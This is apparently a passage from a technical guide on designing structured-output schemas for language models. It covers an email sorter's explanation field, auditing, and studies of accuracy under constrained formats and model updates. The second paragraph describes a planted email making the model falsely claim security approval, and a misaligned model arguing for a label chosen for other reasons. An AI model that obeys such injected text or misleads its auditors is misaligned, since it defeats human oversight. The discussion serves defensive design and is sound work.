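A one-word label gives a reviewer little information. The company could add an explanation field before the label field in the email sorter's schema, without passing the explanation to any other model. Ordinary software would send the label to the mail program and store the explanation where only auditors can read it. Writing the explanation first would also let the model reason before choosing a label, which an answer-only schema doesn't allow.

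Letting the model explain its label to an auditor reopens a free-text channel. A planted email could make the model write that the security team has already approved the message, and a misaligned model could argue for a label it chose for other reasons. The auditor should therefore read the original email and choose a label before reading the explanation. The software should show the explanation as plain text, without working links or images. The auditor's verdict can go back into the system as one of two values, "label correct" or "label wrong".

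An explanation doesn't prove how the model reached its answer. Galeone and colleagues found replies in which the reasoning was right but the answer field was wrong, with no attacker involved. Auditors can catch such contradictions, but they can't rely on a convincing explanation as evidence that a label is honest. Explanations are mainly useful for pointing auditors to the sentence in the email that supposedly justified the label, so they can check it.

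Someone can easily undo the separation for convenience, by asking a model to summarize a month of explanations or by using them to train the next sorter. In either case, another model reads the explanations. The summarizing model would need the same treatment as any other reader of untrusted text. The explanations may also quote private emails, so the store needs access rules at least as strict as those for the mailboxes.

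### The work of designing the interface

Even schemas much simpler than the bug fixer's depend on details that are easy to get wrong. Nguyen and colleagues had four small models classify film reviews, with a prompt that asked for "Positive" or "Negative". Accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 percentage points when the engine allowed only substitutes such as "Favorable" or "Disappointing", but it did not fall when the engine enforced the two labels from the prompt.

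Haiku 4.5's score also fell as Fan made the JSON schema longer and more nested, from 90.3% to 86.0% and then to 55.3%. Each field a safety designer adds for confidence, evidence or sources takes up part of the reply and may give an attacker another value to falsify.

Galeone and colleagues automated some of this work with AloLab, in which a strong model repeatedly uses the target model's mistakes to rewrite the prompt. With a basic prompt, GPT-4o gave no usable answers on GSM8K because it wrapped its JSON in code-block markers. With AloLab's prompts, 95.2% of GPT-4o's answers were both correct and valid. The five tuning runs for each smaller model took roughly 5,000 to 10,000 calls to that model per problem set. A tuned prompt still provides no guarantee against an attacker.

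Developers can also train the model to fit the constraint. Biagiola and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5 32B for writing programs that their TypeScript checker accepts. This raised its success rate under the constraint from 72.3% to 77.6%. The trained model still did better without the constraint, at 82.0%.

Developers have to repeat accuracy tests regularly, even if the schema stays the same, because the model can change. With the same prompt and an enforced XML grammar, Lee and colleagues measured 86.7% accuracy on mathematics problems for GPT-5 nano and 29.5% for the newer GPT-5.4 nano, which often filled the answer field with a placeholder instead of solving the problem. Results can also change for a model with the same name. Fan's first test of Sonnet 4.6 with the long schema gave 93%, and later reruns gave 60% and 63%, which Fan attributes to changes in the provider's service.
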